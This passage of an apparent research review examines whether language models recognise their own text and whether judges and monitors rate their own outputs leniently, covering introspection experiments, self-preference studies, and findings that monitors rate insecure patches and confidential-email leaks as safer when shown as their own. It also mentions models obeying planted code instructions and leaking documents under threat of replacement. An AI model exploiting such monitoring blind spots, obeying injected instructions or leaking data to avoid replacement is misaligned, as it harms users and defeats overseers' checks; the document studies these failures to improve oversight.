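When Qwen simply read texts by humans, ChatGPT and itself, its last-layer activations formed a separate cluster for each source. This alone is weak evidence of self-recognition, since any model that registers style should process different authors differently. But when the researchers asked Qwen whether it had written each text, the boundary between its own texts and the rest became sharper, while the boundary between human and ChatGPT texts blurred. That looks more like a distinction between "mine" and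 "not mine". However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of the activations, which can exaggerate how cleanly groups separate.

The researchers then used labelled examples to find the activation patterns typical of each source. For a new text, they measured which source's patterns the model's activations matched better, then edited the activations so that the model gave the corresponding answer.

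| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | After, against human texts | After, against the hardest rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 39.4% | 83.3% | 99.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 66.2% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 48.8% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 72.5% |

The activations hold usable information about authorship, but much less when the other author is also a model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor original answers to the last step of processing, which compresses thousands of numbers into probabilities for words. That explanation seems incomplete, because Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to pick out their own summaries even though they answered through the same kind of step. The models that answered poorly may not have learned to use the information when asked about authorship.

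It is also unclear whether the information is special to the model that wrote the text. A classifier trained on the texts alone might separate them just as well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar result when models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input matched the models' predictions, so the task did not require access to the activations. Labelled activations could help a developer trace a text, but they don't show that a model recognizes its own writing in a way an outsider could not.

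### Asking a model whether it meant a word

So far, the model has been judging a finished text. An agent reviewing its work in the same conversation could in principle also use whatever it was about to write before the text appeared. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, used a prefill to test this on Claude models.

A researcher shows the model a sentence and asks which word comes to mind. Before the model can answer, the researcher fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models typically, and correctly, call it an accident.

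The researcher then repeats the conversation, this time adding the direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it processes the original sentence. The text is the same up to the model's final answer, but Claude Opus 4.1 now tends to say that it meant the word, and makes up a reason why bread came to mind.

Lindsey obtained the direction by recording a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Because the model was about to talk about bread at that point, adding the direction may imitate a plan to say the word.

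The main experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, counted how often the tested model disowned the word. Adding the matching concept reduced these denials significantly at some layers. Several controls narrow down the reason:

- Adding the direction for a different, random word served as a comparison, so the effect is not simply a result of disturbing the activations.
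- Adding the matching direction only after the prefill, while the model read the user's question, did not have a similar effect.
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the added concept had not overwritten what it read.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree. The count was fairly generous. In the "bread" example, the study did not count Opus 4.1's response as a denial, even though the model claimed the word, then found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

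### Checking a text against an earlier plan

A judgement based on style should not change in this experiment, because "bread" has the same style in both versions. The versions differ only in the activations from before the word appeared, so the model must be using those activations, directly or indirectly, when it decides whether the word was its own. Plausibly, it compares the word with what it had been about to say.

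A less ambitious reading is that the added direction could make the model treat the sentence as related to bread, without creating anything like a plan to say "bread". The model would then accept the word because it fits the context. Copying the sentence correctly shows that the model can still identify the words it read, but not that it interprets them the same way. Lindsey allows for a range of mechanisms, from recomputing a likely answer using the original words to consulting a stored intention.

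When an agent reviews its own conversation, its check of whether it wrote a text depends on activations from that conversation. A fresh copy of the model that receives only the finished text never had those activations, so it has to rely on style and content. The two kinds of self-recognition may therefore involve quite different processes, even though researchers measure both by asking "did you write this?"

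### The dispute over introspection

Whether this counts as introspection, meaning that a model observes its own internal state, is part of a wider dispute. Most of the argument concerns a different experiment by Lindsey, who told models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

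A year later, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reproduced existing versions of this experiment on a wide range of models and tested whether factors other than introspection could explain the results. The results were "fairly messy", and such factors could account for much of the apparent success. Shiller concludes that they generally weaken the case for introspection, but that a definite answer is not yet possible. The most promising models belong to companies that do not give outsiders access to their activations, so it is up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different.

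Other studies have mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes under Lindsey's strict definition. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports more favourable results for a 32-billion-parameter open model. When asked plainly, the model almost always denied an injection, although its activations carried signs of one. Better information in the prompt raised detection to 39.9%. As in Zhou and colleagues' authorship results, the model's activations contained information that its answer left out.

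One objection is that adding any concept may make a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection or entropy* examines this by asking open models unrelated factual questions during an injection, and argues that the models' reports do not meet Lindsey's criteria for introspection. In the prefill experiment, a general bias towards "yes, I meant it" should also appear when the researcher adds a random word's direction. The random-word control therefore answers much of this objection for the Claude models, but not for models that nobody has tested this way.

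Another doubt is that models may detect only that something is wrong. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to their input, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. This does not explain the prefill result well, because an added anomaly should make a model more likely to reject "bread" as its own, and adding the matching concept made it less likely to. But the finding does support the less ambitious reading, that adding "bread" to the activations works much like mentioning bread in the sentence.

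The doubts weaken the claim that a model observes its own intentions, and they are a good reason to repeat the prefill test outside Anthropic. They do much less to weaken the narrower finding that changing earlier activations can change whether Claude accepts a word as its own. They also have little bearing on Ackerman and Panickssery's direction, since a signal can control a model's claims of authorship even if the model can't observe that signal.

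For monitoring, it matters more whether a model can identify its own writing more reliably than an outsider could. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party that needs no more computation. An agent's recollection would then have to be more reliable than the log kept by the software that runs it. Even Lindsey describes the abilities in these experiments as highly unreliable.

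A random "bread" is also easy to catch. Suppose the manager asks the inbox agent to forward a report to a colleague, and someone replaces the agent's command with one that has a different address. The false command would match nearly everything the agent had planned to do. A check against earlier intentions could catch it only if the agent had already settled on the right address and compared that detail. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 missed most insertions, so there is little reason to expect an agent to catch this one.

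## Judges that score their own work

Most research on whether models judge their own text more leniently has tested models that score answers, because researchers can compare their scores with independent opinions of the same answers. Many of these judges appear to show self-preference, a tendency to score their own answers higher than the quality warrants. But a capable model's answers are often better than the alternatives, so a judge that usually picks its own may be choosing correctly.

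### Recognition or familiarity

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to favour their own news summaries. Across versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 given different amounts of recognition training, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

Fine-tuning of any kind might have produced this pattern, so the researchers also trained versions of both models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of summaries. Those versions followed the same linear trend. Training might also have improved the models' writing, which would justify the preference. But after the researchers excluded runs that had ruined the writing, judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries to the originals only 46% of the time.

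Panickssery and colleagues did not claim that this proved causation. One remaining problem is that the recognition and preference tests had almost the same layout, in which the model chose between two summaries. A model trained to choose its own summary in that layout might keep doing so when the question changes from authorship to quality.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a rival explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable. They measured predictability by perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is:

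$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A judge's perplexity on a text is computed from *p*, the probability it gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if every probability were 1/10, it would be 10. Because a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, a judge that gives higher scores to predictable text will tend to favor its own, even if it can't identify the author.

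Wataoka and colleagues used conversations and human votes from Arena. They could calculate perplexity for six of their eight judges. Most of the six favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six treated their own answers much like other answers.

The familiarity account predicts this, but the researchers could not obtain perplexities for two of the judges, including GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference. They added newer Llama models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did. But the collection had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers could not tell whether perplexity explained any preference the models had for them.

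### How much of a preference is bias

Suppose a copy of the inbox agent's model judges 100 pairs of email summaries, each with one summary it wrote and one that another model wrote. Its own summary is better in 80 pairs, according to independent labels, and it picks its own in 85.

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own is better | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| The other is better | 9 | 11 | 20 |
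| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compared with an even split, 85% looks like a bias of 35 points. But the judge's summaries deserved to win 80 times, so only the excess of 5 points can be bias. That excess is itself the difference between two kinds of error. The judge gave itself 9 wins it hadn't earned and denied itself 4 that it had. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this as:

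$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m)$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in a share *a* of pairs, and the judge picks it at a rate of *m* when it is better and *u* when it is worse. The rate at which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share of pairs in which that answer is better, is (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *m*). If *a* = 0.80, *u* = 0.45 and *m* = 0.95, the difference is 0.20 × 0.45 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.05.

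The same judge looks far worse on other measures. It picks its own summary in 45% of the pairs where that summary is worse. Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the difference between how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. This judge agrees 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, a bias of 40 points.

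Their result for GPT-4 shows how much this choice matters. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 comparisons where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.5%), a difference of 52 percentage points. Yet across all these comparisons, GPT-4 picked its own answer 89.9% of the time and people picked it 87.6% of the time, a difference of only 2.3 points.

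The 52-point figure is more relevant to monitoring because a monitor has to catch its own bad work. But it isn't good evidence of favouritism. GPT-4's answers were usually better, so any judge that chose the usual winner's style when the better answer was unclear would make most of its mistakes in GPT-4's favour.

### Checking for ordinary mistakes

Independent labels can come from people or from software that checks answers. For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote among gold judges, which are models that wrote none of the answers being compared, to decide which answer is better. This means a judge's fairness isn't measured against its own verdicts, but the gold judges are also language models and may share that judge's preferences.

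Perfect labels don't remove the effect of question difficulty. A judge that got a maths question wrong probably finds it hard, and may struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge to choose again.

In the inbox example, the judge wrongly picked its own summary in 9 of the 20 pairs where the other was better. Suppose the researcher replaces the judge's summaries in those pairs with poor ones by a third model, and the judge wrongly picks those in 8 of the 20. Then the judge is bad at these comparisons, and self-preference can explain only one of its 9 errors.

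Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. Self-preference remained statistically significant in about half of the cases.

In a reproduction of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 47% to 49% of the time, but it picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5 did much the same. The rate for GPT-4's own summaries would normally count as strong self-preference, but the comparison with other models' summaries weakens the original evidence that these two models favoured themselves. However, the new labels came from GPT-5 and not from people.

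Some judges still favoured their own answers after the check. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to pick its own wrong answer than another model's, and Qwen2.5 72B was 19 points more likely. Larger models tended to have more of this remaining bias. The strongest models make fewer mistakes, so their samples of wrong answers were small (58 for Llama and 50 for Qwen).

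### Scoring against a list of criteria

A judge that works from a rubric answers a series of yes-or-no questions about one answer, such as whether it avoids commas. This is closer to a monitor's job than choosing between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that software could check, so they knew exactly which verdicts were wrong. They measured self-preference as a ratio:

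$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a judge wrongly passes its own failures and those of unrelated models at the same rate. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the judges assessed whether code met each of a series of tests. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, but only about 1.9% of the failures by unrelated models, which gives a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and Qwen 3 235B's was 0.8. Most ratios were much closer to 1 on IFEval, a test of following simple instructions.

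A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's, so Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failure. This rules out differences in the difficulty of the tests, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code, it could easily misread it again as the judge. It would then pass its own error without favouring itself at all, and hiding the author's name would not help. (The section on choosing a monitor returns to shared errors.)

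The researchers also tested both explanations from 2024. They asked nine open models whether they had written each answer, then calculated separate ratios for the answers each model recognised as its own and those it did not.

| Test | Ratio for own answers it recognised | Ratio for own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
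| IFEval (simple instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The large difference on LiveCodeBench fits the idea that recognition leads to leniency, but the quality heuristic could produce the same correlation. A judge that mistakes faulty code for good code will pass it, and may also identify it as its own because it seems good.

To test the perplexity account, Pombal and colleagues compared the judges' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity. If perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should have fallen to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Perplexity therefore doesn't fully explain the result on code, but the matching was rough, because a judge's own answers could still be more predictable than the others within the same quarter. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges'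 own answers to be informative.

Two other results are relevant to the design of monitors. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against criteria. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, judges were slightly more likely to favour themselves on criteria that describe a fault, the kind a monitor usually applies.

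### What happens when a label names the author

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from their experiment by having every model choose from the same sentences instead of writing its own. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each, 30 times, to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

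Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. After this adjustment, the average advantage for a judge's own selections was still 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 points when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

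The researchers left out two judges after seeing their scores, which is a fair reason for suspicion. They also fitted a version of the model that included all ten judges and allowed self-preference to differ between them, and again found no significant average effect. But self-preference varied a lot between judges, so some may favour themselves while others mark themselves down, even if the average is near zero.

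The researchers then paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed each selection twice, once labelled as the judge's own and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label. The true author changed scores by only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but lowered them more for work labelled as another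 model's.

Panickssery and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024. Swapping the labels on two summaries reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on one collection of news articles, but made no clear difference on another collection or for Llama 2. Chae and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it covers more judges and because the labels named no model, so the reputation of famous models could not affect the results.

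Familiarity can't explain a change in score when only the label changes. Chae and colleagues also argue that if judges preferred familiar text, they should have favoured their own unlabelled selections, since each model had a recognisable pattern of choices. This second argument is weaker because a list of sentences from a shared pool may not be much more predictable to the model that chose them, so the experiment may have removed the familiarity along with the style.

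A repeat of the label test with research proposals found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. A developer therefore can't assume that labelling everything as another model's work will make a monitor stricter on every criterion.

### Models that share a taste

Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models prefer descriptions written by language models to those written by people. Five models described the same products, scientific papers and films, and all five then chose between each description and a human one. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own descriptions.

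For each topic, five models each judged writing by all five, giving 25 results, including five in which a model judged its own writing. Żatuchin subtracted the average of the other 20 results from the average of these five. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 overall.

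To check whether the 1.9-point premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin matched the five judges to the five writers in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the premium each time. Seventeen arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The test would detect a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but could easily miss one of 2 or 3 points.

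The preference for text from any AI model was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A monitor with this preference could be lenient towards AI writing in general without favouring its own.

The reanalysis covers no model newer than 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest. The reanalysis uses Laurito and colleagues' public data, so others can check it.

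### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison for the judge's own work | Measure of favouritism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Other models' answers, with human votes | Gap in agreement with people | 52 points for GPT-4 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Other models' equally bad answers | Extra chance of picking its own bad answer | About a tenth of earlier estimates |
| Pombal and colleagues | Unrelated models' failures | Ratio of failures wrongly passed | 0.8 to 20 on code |
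| Chae and colleagues | Other models' selections, with no prose | Extra points after adjusting for quality and severity | About 0 without labels |
| Żatuchin | Other models' descriptions, each against a human one | Extra share of choices | 1.9 points, not significant |

Much of the disagreement comes from which decisions each study counts. Pombal and colleagues looked only at failures, where any leniency is an error. Because Żatuchin counted every choice, a bias that appeared only in a few bad cases would barely change the average, so both results could be true of the same model.

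The judges' opportunities to favour themselves also differed by task. Code can contain the judge's own misunderstandings, which a list of story elements cannot. Code that fails a test is also wrong, while a product description can be judged worse than a human one without being wrong in the same sense.

Averages also hide differences between judges. Żatuchin cites a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured themselves and nine did the opposite. In Pombal and colleagues' results, the two OpenAI models had by far the largest ratios. A developer would need to test the particular model that will serve as the monitor.

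The evidence for the effect of labels is more consistent than the evidence for self-preference without them. It also suggests leaving out the author's name as an easy precaution. This won't help if the text's position in the conversation already presents it as the monitor's own, a problem the next section discusses.

### Favouring related models

A company's monitor often belongs to the same family as the agent, meaning the same developer built both with a similar design or similar training. Pombal and colleagues also calculated their ratio for models in the same family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass a failure by GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model, as one by an unrelated model. GPT-OSS 120B had a ratio of 9 for GPT-5's failures and 6 for its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures.

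In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference using judges that never scored their own answers. According to Żatuchin, judges from four families of open models gave other models in their family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, after adjusting for the quality of each family's answers. In Laurito and colleagues' data, by contrast, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed slightly less preference for each other's text than Żatuchin's model predicted, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about families in general.

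Replacing the agent's own model as judge with a smaller or newer one from the same company may therefore leave much of the leniency in place. Shared mistakes could again be the reason, since related models are likely to misunderstand the same problems.

### Training a judge to claim a text

Comparisons between existing models can't show whether recognition causes preference. St. Amand and colleagues tested this more directly by giving judges the recognition training described earlier. Before and after training, each judge ranked its base model's answers alongside those of the other models, using the 805 varied instructions in AlpacaEval.

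Training on pairs of everyday chatbot answers in the user's turn, the format most like the ranking task, had the strongest effects. After this training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts raised them by 0.14 and 0.37 places, respectively. Other kinds of training had weaker and less consistent effects.

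Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. But training made it choose its own answer more often when it only had to pick the better of two. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the small model may not have generalized well from choosing between two answers to ranking several, or that the result may be noise.

Judges trained to identify another model's text as their own also began to rank that text higher. GPT-OSS 20B moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, and Qwen moved GPT-OSS 120B's answers up by 0.33. A sharper sense of style alone would not explain this shift in preference.

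This study is the best evidence so far that learning to claim a text as its own can make a judge prefer it. But it has the same weakness as the 2024 experiment, because the judge may simply learn to select a certain style whenever it has to choose. The effect was strongest in the most similar format, which fits that explanation. The study also did not check whether the new rankings were less accurate. Finally, self-preference may have a different cause in judges that never had such training.

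### Attempts to reduce the bias

One way to reduce self-preference is to make the answers look more alike. Żatuchin reports that self-preference fell by a third to a half when Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote both answers in the same style. Another way is to let several models vote. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on code, GPT-5's ratio of 20 for its own failures fell to 4.2 when a majority of five judges from different families decided. Asking for more reasoning did not reliably help. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval, and in Roytburg and colleagues' tests the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned step by step.

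In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B, which they asked to compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used three gold judges to decide which of its choices were justified. They then calculated four steering directions for layers near the middle of the model from examples of biased and unbiased choices, using two methods, each with and without labels naming each summary's author.

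Three of the four directions reversed 97% of the choices in which the model had unjustifiably preferred its own summary. A prompt that warned the model about self-preference corrected none of them. But the three directions also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which the model had correctly preferred its own summary, and 20% to 50% of those in which it had correctly preferred GPT-3.5's.

In the inbox example, the judge made 87 correct choices and 9 unjustified ones in its own favour. At the rates for the least damaging of the three directions, steering would fix about 9 unjustified choices and spoil about 41 correct ones. Barzdukas and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on examples of good and bad choices, which fixed only 49% of the unjustified choices but spoiled far fewer correct ones. In the inbox example, fine-tuning would fix about 4 choices and spoil about 9, so it would also leave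 the judge less accurate overall.

Steering seems to have made the judge vote against its own text more than it helped the judge assess merit. Roytburg and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later warned that such methods may be correcting the wrong thing. If most apparent self-preference is ordinary error on hard comparisons, many of the "biased" examples used to build the steering directions had little to do with who wrote the text.

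## Monitors that rate actions shown as their own

When a judge favours its own answers, the cause could be their style, their quality, or a mistake it made as the writer and repeated as the judge. Khullar and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation, so the action itself can't explain a difference between its two ratings. Self-attribution bias is therefore easier to detect than self-preference, because a researcher doesn't need to know which rating is right to see that they conflict.

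### How the experiments worked

The coding experiments used patches, which are sets of changes to a program. The researchers compared ratings in a fresh context, where the patch was in the user's turn, with ratings in the previous-turn and same-turn forms, where it was in the assistant's turn. The scoring guide was the same each time.

Khullar and colleagues say they tested ten models, but they list eleven, and one of their tables omits GPT-4o. The models range from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B to Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and none was released after 2025. The models rated four main kinds of action, usually from 0 to 10.

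| Setting | Who produced the action | What the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | The tested models | Whether a patch fixes a real software fault |
| Code risk | The tested models, after obeying instructions planted in the code | How insecure a patch is, and whether to approve it |
| Everyday computer use | None of the tested models | The risk of actions in 200 scenarios, half of them with phishing or scam emails |
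| Confidential email | The tested models, under threat of replacement | The risk of sending company documents to outsiders |

For code correctness, the researchers could check the ratings against each project's software tests. They chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, so that the tested models would also write many bad patches. For code risk, they kept only the patches in which a model had followed the planted instruction and written a vulnerability. The code-risk results therefore show how models rate their own work after they have been misled, which is when a reliable monitor matters most.

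### How far the ratings moved

On code correctness, the monitor's ratings separated faulty patches from working ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn form and 0.89 in the same-turn form. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones.

It isn't clear which model these scores are for. Khullar and colleagues attribute the two lower scores to Claude Sonnet 4 in the text, but according to the caption of the accompanying figure, GPT-5 rated its own code and Sonnet 4 rated that code as an outsider. Either way, the scores are for one model on one task, and other models could do better or worse.

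In one code-risk setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. The harm depends on the starting approval rate, since a rise from 2% to 10% would be far less damaging than one from 15% to 75%.

The largest changes were the drops from 9 or 10 to 0 in the confidential email simulation. Khullar and colleagues attribute these to Claude Opus 4, although their list of models includes Opus 4.1 and not Opus 4. Across the computer-use settings, reversals towards leniency were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals towards severity, so random variation in the ratings can't explain most of them. However, the researchers excluded cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. Those may have been the models' most cautious responses, so excluding them could make the bias look larger than it is.

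*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, gives a more moderate example. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

### Stated and implied authorship

A prompt can indicate who wrote something through an explicit or implicit cue. An explicit cue is a statement such as "you wrote this". An implicit cue comes from the layout of the conversation, as when a patch is in the assistant's turn.

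Khullar and colleagues tested explicit cues by showing models the same insecure patches in a fresh context with different labels. Each prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A model's average ratings under these labels were typically within 0.5 points of each other. The risk ratings were much lower when the patch was in the assistant's turn and the model had actually written it. A developer who tested a monitor only by adding "you wrote this" to the prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that it had almost no bias.

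This result is closer than it may seem to Chae and colleagues' finding that labels change judges' scores, since both studies found small effects. The difference Chae and colleagues found, 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, is about 7% of the range, while half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale is 5%. Only Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with the much larger effect of position.

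Labels can matter much more when a question has no right answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to take a position on 78 moral dilemmas. They then showed each model a position it had not chosen and attributed it to the model, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour the new position over its original one 91% of the time when it was presented as the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. Most of the effect came from the word "your".

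The same label had far less influence on newer models. When the prompt presented the position as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-5.4 adopted it 12% of the time, and the highest rate among the five newer models was 42%. These models may have become better at ignoring false claims about what they said before, but that wouldn't necessarily protect them from an implicit cue, which contains no such claim.

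### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate patches by other models, presented as if the rating model had written them. On code correctness, the AUROC for these off-policy patches was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn forms, the same as in a fresh context, while the on-policy scores fell to 0.92 and 0.89. When the researchers paired many models as writers and raters, ratings were inflated mainly when the writer and rater were the same model.

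This comparison helps to rule out the simpler explanation that a request to rate a patch in the user's turn merely encourages harsher ratings. If it did, the gap should also have appeared when another model had written the patch, but in the coding tests it often didn't. The previous-turn result is more dependable than the same-turn result, because the researchers write in their methods description that they don't present same-turn results for off-policy data, yet they report one.

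The pattern was less consistent outside coding. Ratings in the everyday computer-use scenarios shifted even though those actions were all off-policy. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written as more harmful, on average, when the conversation presented the essays as their own. Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harmful, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful. A test with prefilled examples could therefore make a monitor look fair, lenient or too strict without showing how it would rate its own actions.

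Suppose a developer wants the inbox agent to rate its own actions and raise an alarm at 7 or above. The developer tests it on 100 stored leaks by another model, along with 100 harmless actions. The agent scores 10 of the harmless actions at 5 and the rest at 3 or below. Once in use, it rates its own leaks two points lower than it rated similar leaks in the test.

| Score in the stored test | Number of leaks | Score when the leak is the agent's own | Alarm in the test | Alarm in use |
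|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 25 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 25 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 20 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | No | No |

The agent caught 90 of the 100 leaks in the test but catches only 45 in use. If the scores of harmless actions stay the same, the AUROC falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. Lowering the threshold to 5 would bring the detection rate back to 90% but would also cause 10 false alarms. The developer has no reason to lower it, though, because the agent never gave its own leaks lower scores in the test. Real drops in score would also be less uniform, so no single change to the threshold would correct all of them.

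### The self-correction blind spot

Research on whether models correct mistakes provides separate evidence that position matters. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error in either the user's message or the assistant's turn and let the model continue. In one example, the model points out the mistake and gives the right answer when the user's message says that 1 + 1 equals 3, but ends its turn without correcting the error when it appears in the assistant's turn.

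Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the assistant's turn})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

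A model that corrects an error in a user's turn but not in its own has the knowledge to correct it, so ignorance can't explain the gap. But a user's wrong answer gives the model something to reply to, while a model continuing its own turn hasn't been asked to check anything. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating in every condition, so their results are better evidence that position affects a model's judgement, and not just whether it comments.

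Tsui's errors were also off-policy, and the effect on real mistakes is harder to measure. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a minimum estimate of how many the models knew enough to correct, but many of the rest may have been errors they could not recognise in any context. A fresh context may therefore help much less with such mistakes than it did with Khullar and colleagues' patches, where the ratings in a fresh context were nearly perfect.

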